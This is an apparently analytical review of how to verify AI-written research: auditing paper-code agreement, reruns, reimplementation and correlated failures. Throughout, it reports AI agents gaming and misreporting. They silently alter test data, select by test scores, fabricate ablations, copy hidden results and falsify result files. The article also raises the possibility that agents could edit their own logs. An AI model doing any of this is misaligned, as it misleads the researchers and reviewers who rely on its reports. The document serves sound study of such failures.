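### Searching from both sides

*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches in both directions, with one agent for the paper and another for the code. The first agent extracts claims from the paper and looks up any other work they depend on, such as an earlier paper whose data split was reused. The second searches the repository for the code that matches each claim and labels the claim matched, partly matched, mismatched or not found.

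The second agent can read too much into a vague claim. If the only detail in a paper is that the data were normalised, the agent may assume a particular method and report a conflict when the code uses another. Two more agents therefore review the verdicts. One compares the explanation for each verdict with the paper and, where the explanation goes beyond the text, rewrites the claim more precisely. The other then checks the code again. They do this for at most two rounds, and more rounds brought no improvement.

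Next, an agent starts from the code. It goes through the repository one category at a time, skips whatever the paper's claims already cover, and lists notable steps. Its instructions include examples of what tends to matter, such as extra loss terms, special cases in the evaluation and data filters. Another agent then drops steps that matter little to the paper's contribution. For instance, code that stores numbers at lower precision is central to a paper on compressing models but trivial in many others. If a remaining step has no counterpart in the paper, the system reports a paper omission.

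Liu and colleagues tested Dude on the 92 real cases in SciCoQA and compared it with simpler methods that used the same models and search tools.

| Method | Recall, GPT-5.4 | Precision, GPT-5.4 | Recall, GPT-5.5 | Precision, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58.7% | 91.5% | 64.1% | 93.7% |
| One agent told to search both ways | 64.1% | 84.3% | 64.1% | 86.8% |
| Several agents searching both ways, without negotiation or filtering | 75.0% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 79.1% |
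| Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% | 82.6% | 96.2% |

The single agent's scores aren't directly comparable with the 46.7% from the original benchmark, because the agent could search the repository with tools and a different model judged the answers. Within the table, most of the gain in recall comes from giving the two searches to separate agents. Telling one agent to search both ways raised recall little or not at all, and it lowered precision.

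Filtering accounts for most of the recovery in precision. With GPT-5.4, Dude without its filters had a precision of 74.3%, and its recall was only one point higher. Across four models, the average gain over a single agent was largest for paper omissions, at 28.5 percentage points. Token use rose by only 7% with GPT-5.4 and about 22% with GPT-5.5.

Liu and colleagues use an unusual definition of precision that excludes reports of real discrepancies missing from SciCoQA. Dude found 74 known discrepancies and made 5 invalid reports, which gives a precision of 93.7%. Counting its other valid reports as correct would raise that figure.

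Dude also made 45 valid reports and 3 invalid ones on 20 recent conference papers that nobody had annotated, while a single agent made 29 valid and 3 invalid. This is useful extra evidence because a system can easily end up fitted to the one benchmark its developers use.

Dude still misses cases where the conflict depends on what the code does to the numbers. In one case, the paper left a module's outputs unbounded, but a sigmoid in the code confined them to between 0 and 1. This module appears to be the FiLM layer again. Dude also made some false reports because it treated the simplified settings in demonstration notebooks as those of the real experiment.

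### How far to trust the result of a reading

The discrepancies a strong model reports are usually real. They are also fairly easy to confirm, since the report can point to a passage in the paper and a few lines of code.

Precision can be much lower with other systems and other papers, however. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing systems on 96 repositories written by agents, 28 of which had a conflict that was visible without running the code. Judging by the reported scores, about 59% of the repositories flagged by the paper's own system, ReAgent, really had such a conflict, compared with only 29% of those flagged by the coding agent Codex. Scoring whole repositories is stricter than scoring single reports, because one false report is enough to get a sound repository flagged. Even so, someone should confirm each report before treating it as a fault in the paper.

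A clean report is weak evidence that the paper and code agree. Suppose half of all papers have exactly one meaningful discrepancy, and a model finds 47% of them and never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance of a discrepancy falls only from 50% to about 35%. If the model found 80% of them, the chance would fall to about 17%. The remaining chance would be higher for paper omissions, because models find fewer of them.

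Repeated readings catch more faulty programs but also flag more correct ones. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had a model check short programs against their specifications. All the faulty programs had already passed some tests, so their faults were hard to see. One reading caught 10.7% of them and eight readings caught 30.0%, but by then the model had also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. The wording of the prompt also mattered. On scientific code, presenting one step as the task instead of the whole problem cut the share of correct programs flagged from 68.7% to 36.0%, but it also lowered recall from 87.7% to 72.8%. Precision and recall therefore depend on the model, the prompt and the number of readings, and a checker who changes any of these can't assume that the published figures still apply.

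Comparing the code with the text misses some choices because the text is too vague to contradict. The film-review paper says only "length", so code that counts characters doesn't conflict with it. Dude's negotiation step is designed to remove reports of choices like this. That is right for finding conflicts, but the choice is undocumented and could still affect the result.

A confirmed conflict also doesn't show whether the paper or the code is wrong. Xu and colleagues asked the developers of one bioinformatics tool why part of the training loss was missing from their repository, and learned that the developers had uploaded an earlier version of the code by mistake. The paper may well have described the real experiment correctly. In more than half of the mismatched sentences Xu and colleagues examined, the most likely cause was that the authors had left out code they thought inessential,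 such as training scripts or preprocessing.

Reading also cannot show how much a conflict between the code and the text changes the result. Measuring that requires an experiment with both versions. The sigmoid in the FiLM layer could have improved the paper's results, harmed them or made no difference.

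## When the numbers rerun but the code does something else

Skipping reading the code after a successful rerun would be reasonable if code that gives the reported numbers also tended to match the paper's description. The repositories that Shen and colleagues used to test their auditing system, ReAgent, offer some evidence on this.

### Ninety-six repositories from one system

*AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of agents that improve published machine-learning methods. The agents take a paper and its public code, get the main experiment running, and edit the code over many rounds to raise one target score. They output the best-scoring version and a report on the changes. An AutoSOTA report is therefore narrower than a full paper, and people wrote much of the code behind it.

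The public release has 188 repositories. Shen and colleagues excluded 92: 79 because a dataset or trained model was unavailable, 10 because the code was missing, and 3 because the report was missing. For the other 96, three Claude models flagged possible inconsistencies, and three of the researchers checked each one against the code. The team also inspected the repositories where the models had found nothing. Agents then reran the experiments, and the researchers reviewed the execution logs and repeated some of the failed reruns themselves.

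Reading the code turned up inconsistencies of these kinds in 28 of the repositories:

| Kind | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive implementation discrepancy | a component runs, but its main steps differ from the description | 10 |
| Data or label leakage | test data or answers influence training, tuning or the choice of seed | 7 |
| Fabricated hyperparameters | reported settings are missing from the code or fixed at arbitrary values | 4 |
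| Omitted implementation | a described component is absent | 4 |
| Shell or dummy implementation | a component exists but never takes effect | 1 |
| Hardcoded results | scripts contain the reported figures instead of computing them | 1 |
| Fabricated dataset | the code generates data, or uses a small part of the named dataset | 0 |
| Other | for example, missing dependencies or undocumented settings | 6 |

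The seven named kinds add up to 27 cases, so at least one of the 28 repositories must be counted only because of something in the last row. Leakage differs from the other faults because code that leaks test data can still match its description. The number of repositories whose code conflicts with the text is therefore probably a little below 28.

Rerunning the code gave the reported numbers for 33 of the 96 repositories. Combining the two sets of labels gives this table:

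| Result of the rerun | Inconsistent | Consistent | Share inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported numbers came out | 8 | 25 | 24% |
| They did not | 20 | 43 | 32% |
| All repositories | 28 | 68 | 29% |

In this sample, the code was inconsistent with the text in 29% of all repositories, 24% of those that reran successfully, and 32% of the rest. A successful rerun was therefore weak evidence that the code matched the text. Even this small difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the gap between 24% and 32% runs from about −11 to +26 percentage points. By reading the code, ReAgent caught seven of the eight inconsistent repositories that had passed the rerun.

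The link is weak partly because reruns often fail for mundane reasons. Shen and colleagues attribute most of the failures to broken evaluation scripts, missing data and incomplete repositories. In one case, the report gave an image-quality score of 32.24 and the rerun produced 30.66, although the code matched the text. The file that should have held a trained model was a web page, presumably saved by a failed download.

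The opposite case is more worrying. One report is about estimating how much a treatment changes the outcome for each person. The usual error measure is

PEHE = √( (1/n) × Σ (estimated effect − true effect)² )

where the sum runs over n people. According to the report, this error fell from 0.1829 to 0.1539 after the agent added propensity features, which describe how likely each person was to receive the treatment, and combined several models. The code used an S-learner instead. An S-learner is a single model that takes the treatment as one more input and estimates its effect by comparing predictions with the treatment switched on and off. The improvement of 15.86% matches the AutoSOTA entry for a method called CausalPFN, so this is probably the repository for that paper. A checker could rerun the code, get 0.1539, and wrongly conclude that propensity features help.

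These percentages are a poor basis for generalising because all the repositories come from one system, eight is a small number, and the audit left out half the release. The missing half could well have had more inconsistencies, if developers or agents who lose a dataset are careless in other ways too. The people who labelled the repositories also built ReAgent, and any inconsistency they overlooked counts as agreement.

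### How the automated auditors did

Shen and colleagues compared ReAgent with the coding agent Codex and with Static-Audit, which they adapted from an auditing method in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025). All three used GPT-5.4. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Auditor | Inconsistent repositories caught (of 28) | False alarms (of 68) | Accuracy, reading | Accuracy, rerun | Both correct |
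|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Audit | 28 | 66 | 31.3% | – | – |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 41.7% | 79.2% | 35.4% |
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 78.1% | 90.6% | 70.8% |

Static-Audit's perfect recall means little because it flagged 94 of the 96 repositories. The original version of Static-Audit was designed to find leakage and similar faults, so this was not quite a fair test. ReAgent's 78.1% accuracy is less impressive given that an auditor could score 70.8% by calling every repository consistent, without catching any inconsistent ones. The 23 inconsistent repositories ReAgent caught are a better measure of its value.

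ReAgent first turns each claim in the report into a structured record of the method, data, settings and result. It links the record to the relevant code and uses the record to plan a rerun. The agent that runs the experiment may repair file paths and similar problems but may not change the method. Codex had the same materials and more freedom. In one case, it simplified an experiment to save computing time and then said the reported score of 99.42 could not be verified. ReAgent ran the official evaluation and got 99.42.

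### Three papers checked by their own developers

Text and code can also disagree when an AI scientist writes a whole paper. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) published code reviews of the three papers that the second version of The AI Scientist submitted to a workshop, and all three had conflicts between text and code. These papers were better than the system's typical output, because the researchers had run it several times for each idea and picked the best manuscript.

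The one that passed peer review tests a way of training a recurrent network on sums such as 3+4. A recurrent network reads symbols one at a time and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. The paper adds a penalty for abrupt changes in that state:

penalty = 1/(T − 1) × Σ ‖h(t+1) − h(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the hidden state after symbol t, and T is the number of symbols. But the code applies the formula to the embeddings, the vectors that stand for individual symbols before the network combines them. The embedding of a 3 is the same wherever the 3 appears, so the penalty doesn't directly limit the hidden state. The paper concludes that its penalty doesn't help, but the experiments never tested the penalty it defines. One of the workshop's reviewers, who recommended acceptance, summarised the method as a penalty on the hidden state, which is the natural reading of the text.

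The code also draws the training and test expressions at random from the same small pool, although the paper says that none of its 200 test expressions appear in the training data. Yamada and colleagues measured an overlap of about 57%. The true overlap is probably higher, because the digits 1 to 9 and two operators allow only 162 expressions, and 1,000 random training examples would include nearly all of them. Yamada and colleagues may have counted each distinct shared expression once and divided by 200, which gives about 57%.

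A version of the network with an attention mechanism, which lets it weigh different parts of the input, scored 100% on the test, and did so again when Yamada and colleagues reran the generated code. When they replaced the digits with numbers from 10 to 19, its accuracy fell to 56%, and the plain network's fell from 85% to zero. They concluded that the original task was too easy. Larger numbers also make the sums harder to learn, so the change doesn't isolate the effect of the overlap, but a rerun alone would have made the 100% look reliable.

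The second paper is about how wrong labels affect a classifier's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy. It describes 100 rounds of training with a learning rate that drops at rounds 50 and 75, but the code trains for 20 or 30 rounds and lowers the rate along a smooth curve. The paper reports that temperature scaling, a standard way to correct overconfidence, helped only slightly. The code defines temperature scaling but never uses it. Yamada and colleagues think the writing stage treated the experiment as done because temperature scaling appeared in the plans and code.

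The third paper, on recognising crop pests in photographs, describes "multi-dataset training", but the code trains a separate model on each dataset. An earlier script did train one model on all of them, but it failed to run, and the system then used a simpler one that worked. The AI scientist also wrongly reported the size of the pest dataset as 25,126 images. In this case the human team did the hidden preprocessing, cutting the dataset to a tenth of that size to save time.

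The reviews also found that the second paper's calibration measure agreed with a standard library and that the third paper's robustness score matched its definition. We can't estimate an error rate for today's systems from three papers by a system that wrote its code with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the papers show that conflicts between text and code can remain even when people choose papers partly for correct code.

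A stronger coding agent didn't remove the problem. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) built a system around Claude Code that extends a given paper. They checked three papers the system wrote against its code and results. One describes a step that is only an option in the code, and the experiments never switch it on. Two describe side experiments that the system never ran. Rerunning the main results would not reveal any of these discrepancies.

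### Data that the paper doesn't mention

Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether AI scientists cheat on the test data. They invented a task so that no model could have seen it in training. Each example is a string of coloured shapes, which is accepted only if it meets all the conditions in a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles" and "the fourth symbol is red".

The researchers then flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling the systems. If 30% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that knows the rule perfectly scores only about 70%. A score well above that would suggest the system had used the test labels or changed the test.

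Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist each ran 20 times. Neither trained on the test labels, but both sometimes changed the data. Agent Laboratory used only part of the supplied dataset in one run and created a synthetic dataset in another, and the papers from those two runs didn't mention it. The AI Scientist cut down or replaced the data in five runs. It scored 80.3% in one, 97.5% in another and 100% in the other three, where the ceilings were 70% or 80%. Some of the papers from these five runs didn't disclose the change.

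A rerun would repeat this hidden preprocessing, but a faithful reimplementation on the original file could score 100% only by extraordinary luck, because 30% of the test labels are wrong.

Miyai and colleagues found a subtler version during development. Their system was improving a method that tells familiar kinds of image from unfamiliar ones. The evaluation code loads the two kinds in separate batches, and the coding agent added a step that normalised scores within each batch. Since every image in a batch was of the same kind, the batch statistics contained information about which kind it was. Every rerun would reproduce the apparent gain, and a paper that described the normalisation accurately would match the code. Shuffling the two kinds together before scoring would expose the problem.

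### The luckiest of ten runs

Even code that does exactly what the paper describes can give a misleading number if the paper reports only the best of several runs. Suppose an AI scientist tries ten versions of short-first training on the film reviews, none of them any better than random order. Each score is then μ + ε, the average over many runs plus random variation. If ε follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of n scores is on average

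μ + c(n) × σ

where c(n) is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Number of runs, n | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c(n) | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

The best of ten scores drawn from a distribution with a mean of 86.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 averages about 87.1. The paper would report a 0.8-point gain over random order that was due entirely to chance.

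A rerun can't detect this because the supplied script contains the winning version and its seed, and can omit the other nine runs. The same seed produces the same starting weights and the same order of examples, so the rerun gives the same lucky 87.1, apart from small differences due to hardware.

Running the script with new seeds helps, since the average should fall back towards 86.3. But the published score would still fall within ReproBridge's compatibility interval. Five new runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 give an interval of about 1.5 points either side of their mean, twice the size of the lucky gain. A better check would be to run both classifiers with new seeds and see whether the difference between them remains. The new runs correct the estimate, but they don't prove that anyone picked the best run, because a single unselected run scores at least 1.54 standard deviations above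 the mean about 6% of the time.

An agent that compares many versions on the same 5,000 test reviews may choose one that happens to suit those reviews. Rerunning it with new seeds won't expose this, because the version will keep that advantage whatever the seed. A reimplementation tested on the same split can have the same advantage, so only fresh test data would remove it.

Luo and colleagues tested whether AI scientists use test scores to choose among experiments. For each of 20 projects, they took five candidate experiments with a clear order from best to worst on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores and left the training and validation scores unchanged. A system that ignored test scores would keep choosing the same candidate.

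| System | Candidate chosen | Original scores | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist, second version | best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist, second version | worst on training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

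Both systems clearly use test scores to choose, and The AI Scientist relies on them heavily. The doctored records are more extreme than anything a real project would produce, so the experiment doesn't show how much selection inflates scores in actual papers.

Selection can also be built into a system's stopping rule. Jr. AI Scientist revises its method for up to 50 rounds and stops when the score beats the baseline. If every revision were as good as the baseline and the scores varied independently, the baseline would be the highest of the 51 scores only once in 51 tries, so the system would report an improvement 98% of the time. Real revisions are often worse than the baseline, which lowers that figure, but Miyai and colleagues accept that some of their system's successes may have been due to chance.

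AutoSOTA's rules forbid training on test data and replacing an average over runs with the best run, but the system keeps whichever version scores highest. Over twelve rounds, the score rose from 99.31 to the 99.42 that ReAgent confirmed. If the twelve versions were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.07 points, the best would on average be 0.11 above the mean, which equals the whole gain. Confirming the score by rerunning the code therefore doesn't show whether the improvement is real.

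### What the logs add

The discarded runs leave traces in the system's logs. Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help in detecting faults by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash a set of 200 projects for each of four faults. Half the projects in each set had the fault, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Fault | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
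| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting the best result afterwards | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Given only the paper, the model did no better than chance. This fits what Miyai and colleagues observed. When an AI reviewer complained that a draft had too few ablations, the writing agent often made some up, and the review score rose.

The 74% may be too high for natural faults, because the researchers planted some of the faults by hand, especially leakage and misuse of metrics, and planted faults may be easier to spot. The model also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one paper in five had a given fault, only about 39% of the model's warnings would be right.

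Logs are only useful if they haven't been falsified. Luo and colleagues had to change the logs as well as the code to plant leakage, and an agent with write access to its own logs could do the same. The ReproBridge agent that turned 32.5 seconds into 206 did much the same to its result files. It would be safer for the surrounding system to record every run, including failed ones, somewhere the agent can't edit.

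## Reimplementing the method from the written description

Writing new code from the paper can expose preprocessing that the paper doesn't mention and differences between the paper and its code, both of which a rerun would repeat. However, a mismatch in results may also come from a mistake in the new code.

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents reimplement social-science papers. The most common results in these papers are regression coefficients, such as the estimated effect of giving schoolchildren vouchers for sports clubs.

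### Keeping the published results out of reach

The system first extracts what the agent will need. A language model reads the paper and describes its method, including the data sources, the filters, the construction of each variable and the regression behind each table. It is instructed to leave out coefficients and the direction of any effect. A second model call copies each results table into a grid and blanks the numbers and significance stars, leaving the row and column labels. A third selects the least processed version of the data files available, because an agent given cleaned data would inherit any hidden preprocessing and couldn't expose it.

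The agent then explores the data and writes a Python script for each table to fill in the blanks. It isn't allowed to see the original code, the published results or the paper, a restriction called *information isolation*.

An agent given the original code could translate it, including any steps the paper doesn't mention. An agent given the results could skip the analysis and copy them, as agents often did in early versions of the system. Even if it ran the analysis, it could keep adjusting its choices until its numbers matched. The agent can't be given the paper either, because the prose often reveals the results. Some of Artisan's agents had recovered hidden table entries from the prose.

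The isolation was imperfect because the original code and the paper were on the same machine, outside the agent's folder. Kohler and colleagues therefore relied on instructions, limits on web access and checks afterwards. A program scanned each log for forbidden file paths and web addresses, and a language model checked for other breaches. The researchers reviewed the serious suspected breaches themselves and repeated any run with a leak.

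Another audit looked for results typed into a script instead of computed from the data. It flagged 42 of 335 runs to some degree. Those runs had lower grades on average than the unflagged runs, so typed-in numbers probably didn't inflate the overall results.

Restricting which folders a model can read does not stop it from recalling a paper it saw in training. Kohler and colleagues compared five papers published before the models' knowledge cutoff with five published after it and found no significant difference in grades, but ten papers are too few to rule out an effect. A model would also have had to translate any code it recalled, because none of the original analyses in the main sample used mainly Python.

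### How close the new code came

The main test used 48 economics and political-science papers that the Institute for Replication, which coordinates checks of published research, had classed as fully reproducible with the papers' original code. Since that code was known to give the published numbers, any mismatch had to come from the paper's description, the supplied data, the extraction, the agent or the scoring.

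A program compared the agents' tables with the originals cell by cell. The agents got the sign right for 75% to 91% of the coefficients they produced, depending on the model and the software it ran in. Guessing "positive" every time would have been right for 68%. The strongest system, GPT-5.4 running in the coding tool OpenCode, produced more than 80% of its coefficients within 1.96 standard errors of the published value, and the weakest produced more than half within that range.

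These shares count only the coefficients the agents produced. The strongest system produced 86% of the coefficients it was meant to estimate, so it got the right sign for about 78% of the full set.

The threshold of 1.96 standard errors is also generous. A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary from one random sample to another, but here both analyses use the same sample, so a faithful reimplementation should usually reproduce the published coefficient almost exactly. Just over 40% of the coefficients that the strongest systems produced matched the published values after rounding.

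Kohler and colleagues also gave each number a grade: A for a deviation below 2%, B below 20%, C below 40%, D below 60%, and E for anything larger or with the wrong sign. An F meant there was no number to compare, and Fs didn't count towards the averages for tables and papers. No system averaged an A on more than about a quarter of its tables, or an A or B on more than about 60%. Some of the failures were only differences in units, as when a paper reports dollars but the dataset is in cents.

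Percentage grades suit regression coefficients, because a coefficient is usually the effect the paper is about. For the film-review table, these grades would have the same weakness as separate compatibility intervals. Scores of 86.7% for short-first training and 86.3% for random order would both earn an A, but the difference between them would earn an E.

The results also varied between runs of the same agent. Kohler and colleagues ran two of the systems three times on 20 papers. More than 80% of the tables stayed within one grade, but individual coefficients were less stable. In 25% to 32% of the comparisons between runs, the coefficients differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error, although the agent had the same description and data each time.

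One failed reimplementation is weak evidence against a paper. Several runs are more informative, because a result that varies between them may depend on a choice the description leaves open, though the agent may also be careless.

### Tracing a mismatch to its source

For each number graded below A, GPT-5.4 compared the original code with the agent's and described where they differed. An auditing model then looked for the stage where the error arose. The data might be missing, the paper might omit or contradict what the code does, the extraction might have dropped a detail, or the agent might have ignored the description it received.

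This process traced more than three quarters of the divergences to a specific source. It attributed them most often to the paper omitting or misdescribing something in the code, and second most often to the agents' own mistakes.

Team members manually checked 53 divergences from four short papers. They confirmed that 49 were meaningful, but only 33 of those 49 had correct source labels.

| Source the system blamed | Correct | Unsure | Incorrect |
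|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Paper | 19 | 8 | 2 |
| Extraction | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Other or unknown | 0 | 1 | 2 |

People also found it hard to identify the source of a divergence. Two people who judged the same 27 divergences agreed on the source label in only 13 cases, largely because one answered "unsure" more often. On a set of 334 divergences, the share attributed to the agent was 32.6% with GPT-5.4 as the auditing model and 44.6% with Claude Opus 4.6. The system seems good at finding where two programs differ, but its estimates of how often the agent is at fault are rough.

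The system can assign blame arbitrarily. One paper in the sample used a specialised method to estimate how much of an effect passes through an intermediate cause, and several agents replaced it with a simpler one. The system blamed the agent when Claude Code did this, but blamed the paper when some of the other agents did.

Some gaps are clearly the paper's fault. One paper didn't explain which numbers in its data stood for which political parties. Claude Code assumed that Democrats were 100, and OpenCode with GPT-5.4 correctly assumed 200. Claude Code's guess was reasonable, since a widely used dataset on votes in the US Congress codes Democrats as 100. In another paper, the codes A4 and A5 indicated support for the Democrats, but Claude Code picked A1 and A2.

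A third paper reported an F-statistic, which in this kind of regression measures how strongly one variable predicts another, but didn't specify which of several versions it used. Claude Code took the default from a Python library. OpenCode worked out the Kleibergen-Paap version by hand, and this was the version the original Stata code reported. An economist might consider that version the obvious choice, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the paper needed to specify it.

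In all three cases, OpenCode's results earned a B and Claude Code's earned a C or D. The papers were equally incomplete for both agents, but OpenCode guessed the missing details better. Kohler and colleagues point out that this is why stronger agents have fewer errors traced to the paper. A match therefore doesn't prove that the description is complete, and the number of errors blamed on a paper is a poor measure of how much it leaves out.

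### Success with and without the authors' code

People have the same difficulty with incomplete descriptions. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2025), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues selected 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016 and tried to reproduce the 22 for which they could get the data and hardware. They used the original code where it was available and wrote their own where it wasn't. They spent at most 40 hours on each paper and didn't contact the authors.

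| Materials available | Papers | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Counting partial successes, the team reproduced 86% of the papers with code and 33% of those without. But the sample is very small. If code made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The team also counted a paper as a success if every experiment it finished agreed with the paper, and for one of the successes it finished only one experiment out of ten.

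Descriptions of the data seemed especially important. In five papers, the dataset available online differed from the one described, and four papers didn't explain how the data was split for training and testing. The team didn't reproduce any of those papers.

Edward Raff, a machine-learning researcher who spent years writing algorithms from scratch for his own software library, made an earlier and larger set of attempts. In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* (The Gradient, 2020), he reports trying to reproduce 255 papers without looking at the original code and succeeding with 162 (64%). He avoided the code because it could bias his attempt and because a bug in it might explain a good result.

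Raff's success rate is nearly twice the 33% in the later study, but the two aren't directly comparable. He had no 40-hour limit, chose papers relevant to his library, and got better with practice. He also emailed authors about 50 papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 for which he got a reply but only one of the other 24. Authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, so the replies may not explain the whole difference. Still, many of the papers probably lacked details that their authors could easily supply. If an AI scientist wrote the paper, there may be no one to ask, and a checker would have to look for those details in the system's plans and logs.

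Raff never used the papers' shared code, and found that its availability was at best a weak sign that a paper would reproduce. Gundersen and colleagues did use shared code and found it very helpful. These findings are compatible if sharing code helps mainly because people can run it, and if papers with shared code aren't described much better than others. That also means the 86% mostly measures reruns.

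### Removing the code one function at a time

The difference between a rerun and a reimplementation can be a matter of degree. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, tested the range in between with the benchmark AutoExperiment. They took the code for four machine-learning papers and picked 85 important functions, averaging 26 lines each. They removed one or more functions at a time and asked an agent to write replacements, run the experiments and report the results. The agent could read the paper with its numerical results removed. It passed only if every result was within 5% of what the original code gave.

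The best agent, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 36.5% of the tasks with one function missing and 9.6% with two. With five missing, most models' pass rates were close to zero. These models are old, but the pattern is still useful. If an agent had an independent 36.5% chance of getting each missing function right, it would pass 13.3% of the tasks with two missing and 0.6% with five. Most of the steep drop is therefore expected when every function has to be right. A full reimplementation has many more pieces, so an agent can write most of them correctly and still get the wrong number.

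The researchers also tried withholding the paper from an agent that used GPT-4o. With one function missing, models often did fairly well without the paper, presumably because the surrounding code shows what the missing part should do. The paper mattered more as the researchers removed more functions. A test that keeps most of the code therefore reveals little about whether the written description is good enough.

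### What current agents can rebuild

Current agents can attempt to reimplement whole papers. PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark, asked agents to build the code for machine-learning papers from scratch. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 93 papers in fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry, biology and robotics. The agent gets a paper, a specification of the experiment to rebuild, and the specialised software it needs.

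PaperBenchX leaves published values visible and discourages copying by checking how the agent obtained its result. When the agent finishes, the evaluators delete its output, run its code again in a fresh environment without internet access, and score only what that run produces. The scoring criteria, which experts wrote and the agent can't see, cover the model of the physical system, the execution of the simulation, and the evidence for the paper's claim. Rerunning the code stops an agent from submitting a copied output file, but it can't show whether the agent adjusted its choices until the answer came close to the published value.

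The best system, GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, earned an average of 59% of the available credit. It scored above 90%, which counts as a full reproduction, on 13 of the 93 papers. For 71 of the papers, none of the ten systems achieved a full reproduction. The experts had built a working version of every task, so these failures aren't evidence against the papers.

The agents did worst on the last step, showing that the results supported the claim. Averaged across the systems, they earned 43% of the credit for this step, compared with about 62% each for building the model and running it. A simulation can run without errors and still represent the wrong physical system. On a task about a device that couples light into an optical chip, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for execution but 41.9% for validation.

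Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, got much better results from an older model. They tested their workflow, Paper-replication, on four papers about using machine learning to solve or discover physical equations. GPT-5.4 worked on each paper three times without access to the original code. It divided each paper into targets, such as a table entry or the shape of a curve, and had to produce evidence for each one.

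When the paper leaves out a detail, the workflow requires the agent to record the question, its assumption, how it tested that assumption, and the evidence for its final choice. Programs outside the agent's control check that every result comes from a recorded run and isn't copied from the paper's own figures. The agent can't mark the project as complete until it has matched every target.

All twelve attempts finished, and together they matched all 158 targets. But the agent chose both the targets and the standard for accepting each one. For one paper, it listed 8 targets in two attempts and 25 in the third. For another, the three attempts used the same kind of standard for only 5 of 11 comparable claims.

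Hans and Bilionis compared 39 numerical results with fixed thresholds based on the papers' reported accuracy, and 37 passed. The agent had accepted both of the results that failed, one with an error of 4.8% against a limit of 1% and the other with an error of 16.4% against a limit of 10%.

The gap between the near-perfect score here and the 14% in PaperBenchX probably reflects differences in the tests more than in the agents. PaperBenchX covers more fields, requires unfamiliar software and uses hidden standards that experts wrote. The four papers here date from 2016 to 2023, so GPT-5.4 could also have seen their public code in training. Agents can rebuild some published methods from text, but an agent's own report that a result matches isn't enough to show that it does.

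Agents can also learn to fill gaps more sensibly. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model called Faraday, trained to direct a larger coding agent. Each task hides one results figure in a paper and gives the agent an hour to recreate it, using a smaller experiment if necessary. Faraday scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the tasks from scientific fields that weren't in its training. Better guesses make a reimplementation more likely to succeed but less likely to reveal what the paper left out.

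### When two implementations share a mistake

Two reimplementations that agree with each other but disagree with the paper are strong evidence that the paper is wrong only if they are independent. Even separate programmers, or separate runs of one model, may fill a gap in the text with the same guess.

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s with *N-version programming*, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and the system takes a majority vote on each output. The method works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, who did not communicate with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers ran each version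 on a million random inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the individual programs were extremely reliable, but that two or more failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They combined 23 models with three programming languages and got 48 programs that passed the initial tests. If program i fails on a share pᵢ of the inputs and failures are independent, the probability that at least two programs fail on the same input is

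P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) − Σ pᵢ ∏(1 − pⱼ)

where the last product runs over all programs j other than i. The formula subtracts the probability that no program fails and the probability that exactly one does. It predicted about 115 shared failures in a million inputs, and Ron and colleagues found 429.

Many of these failures came from the same mistake. Part of the task was to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. If the points form an obtuse triangle, the circle with the longest side as its diameter is smaller and still contains all three.

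Using different languages or agents didn't prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues found that 81 of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of 158 pairs written by different agents.

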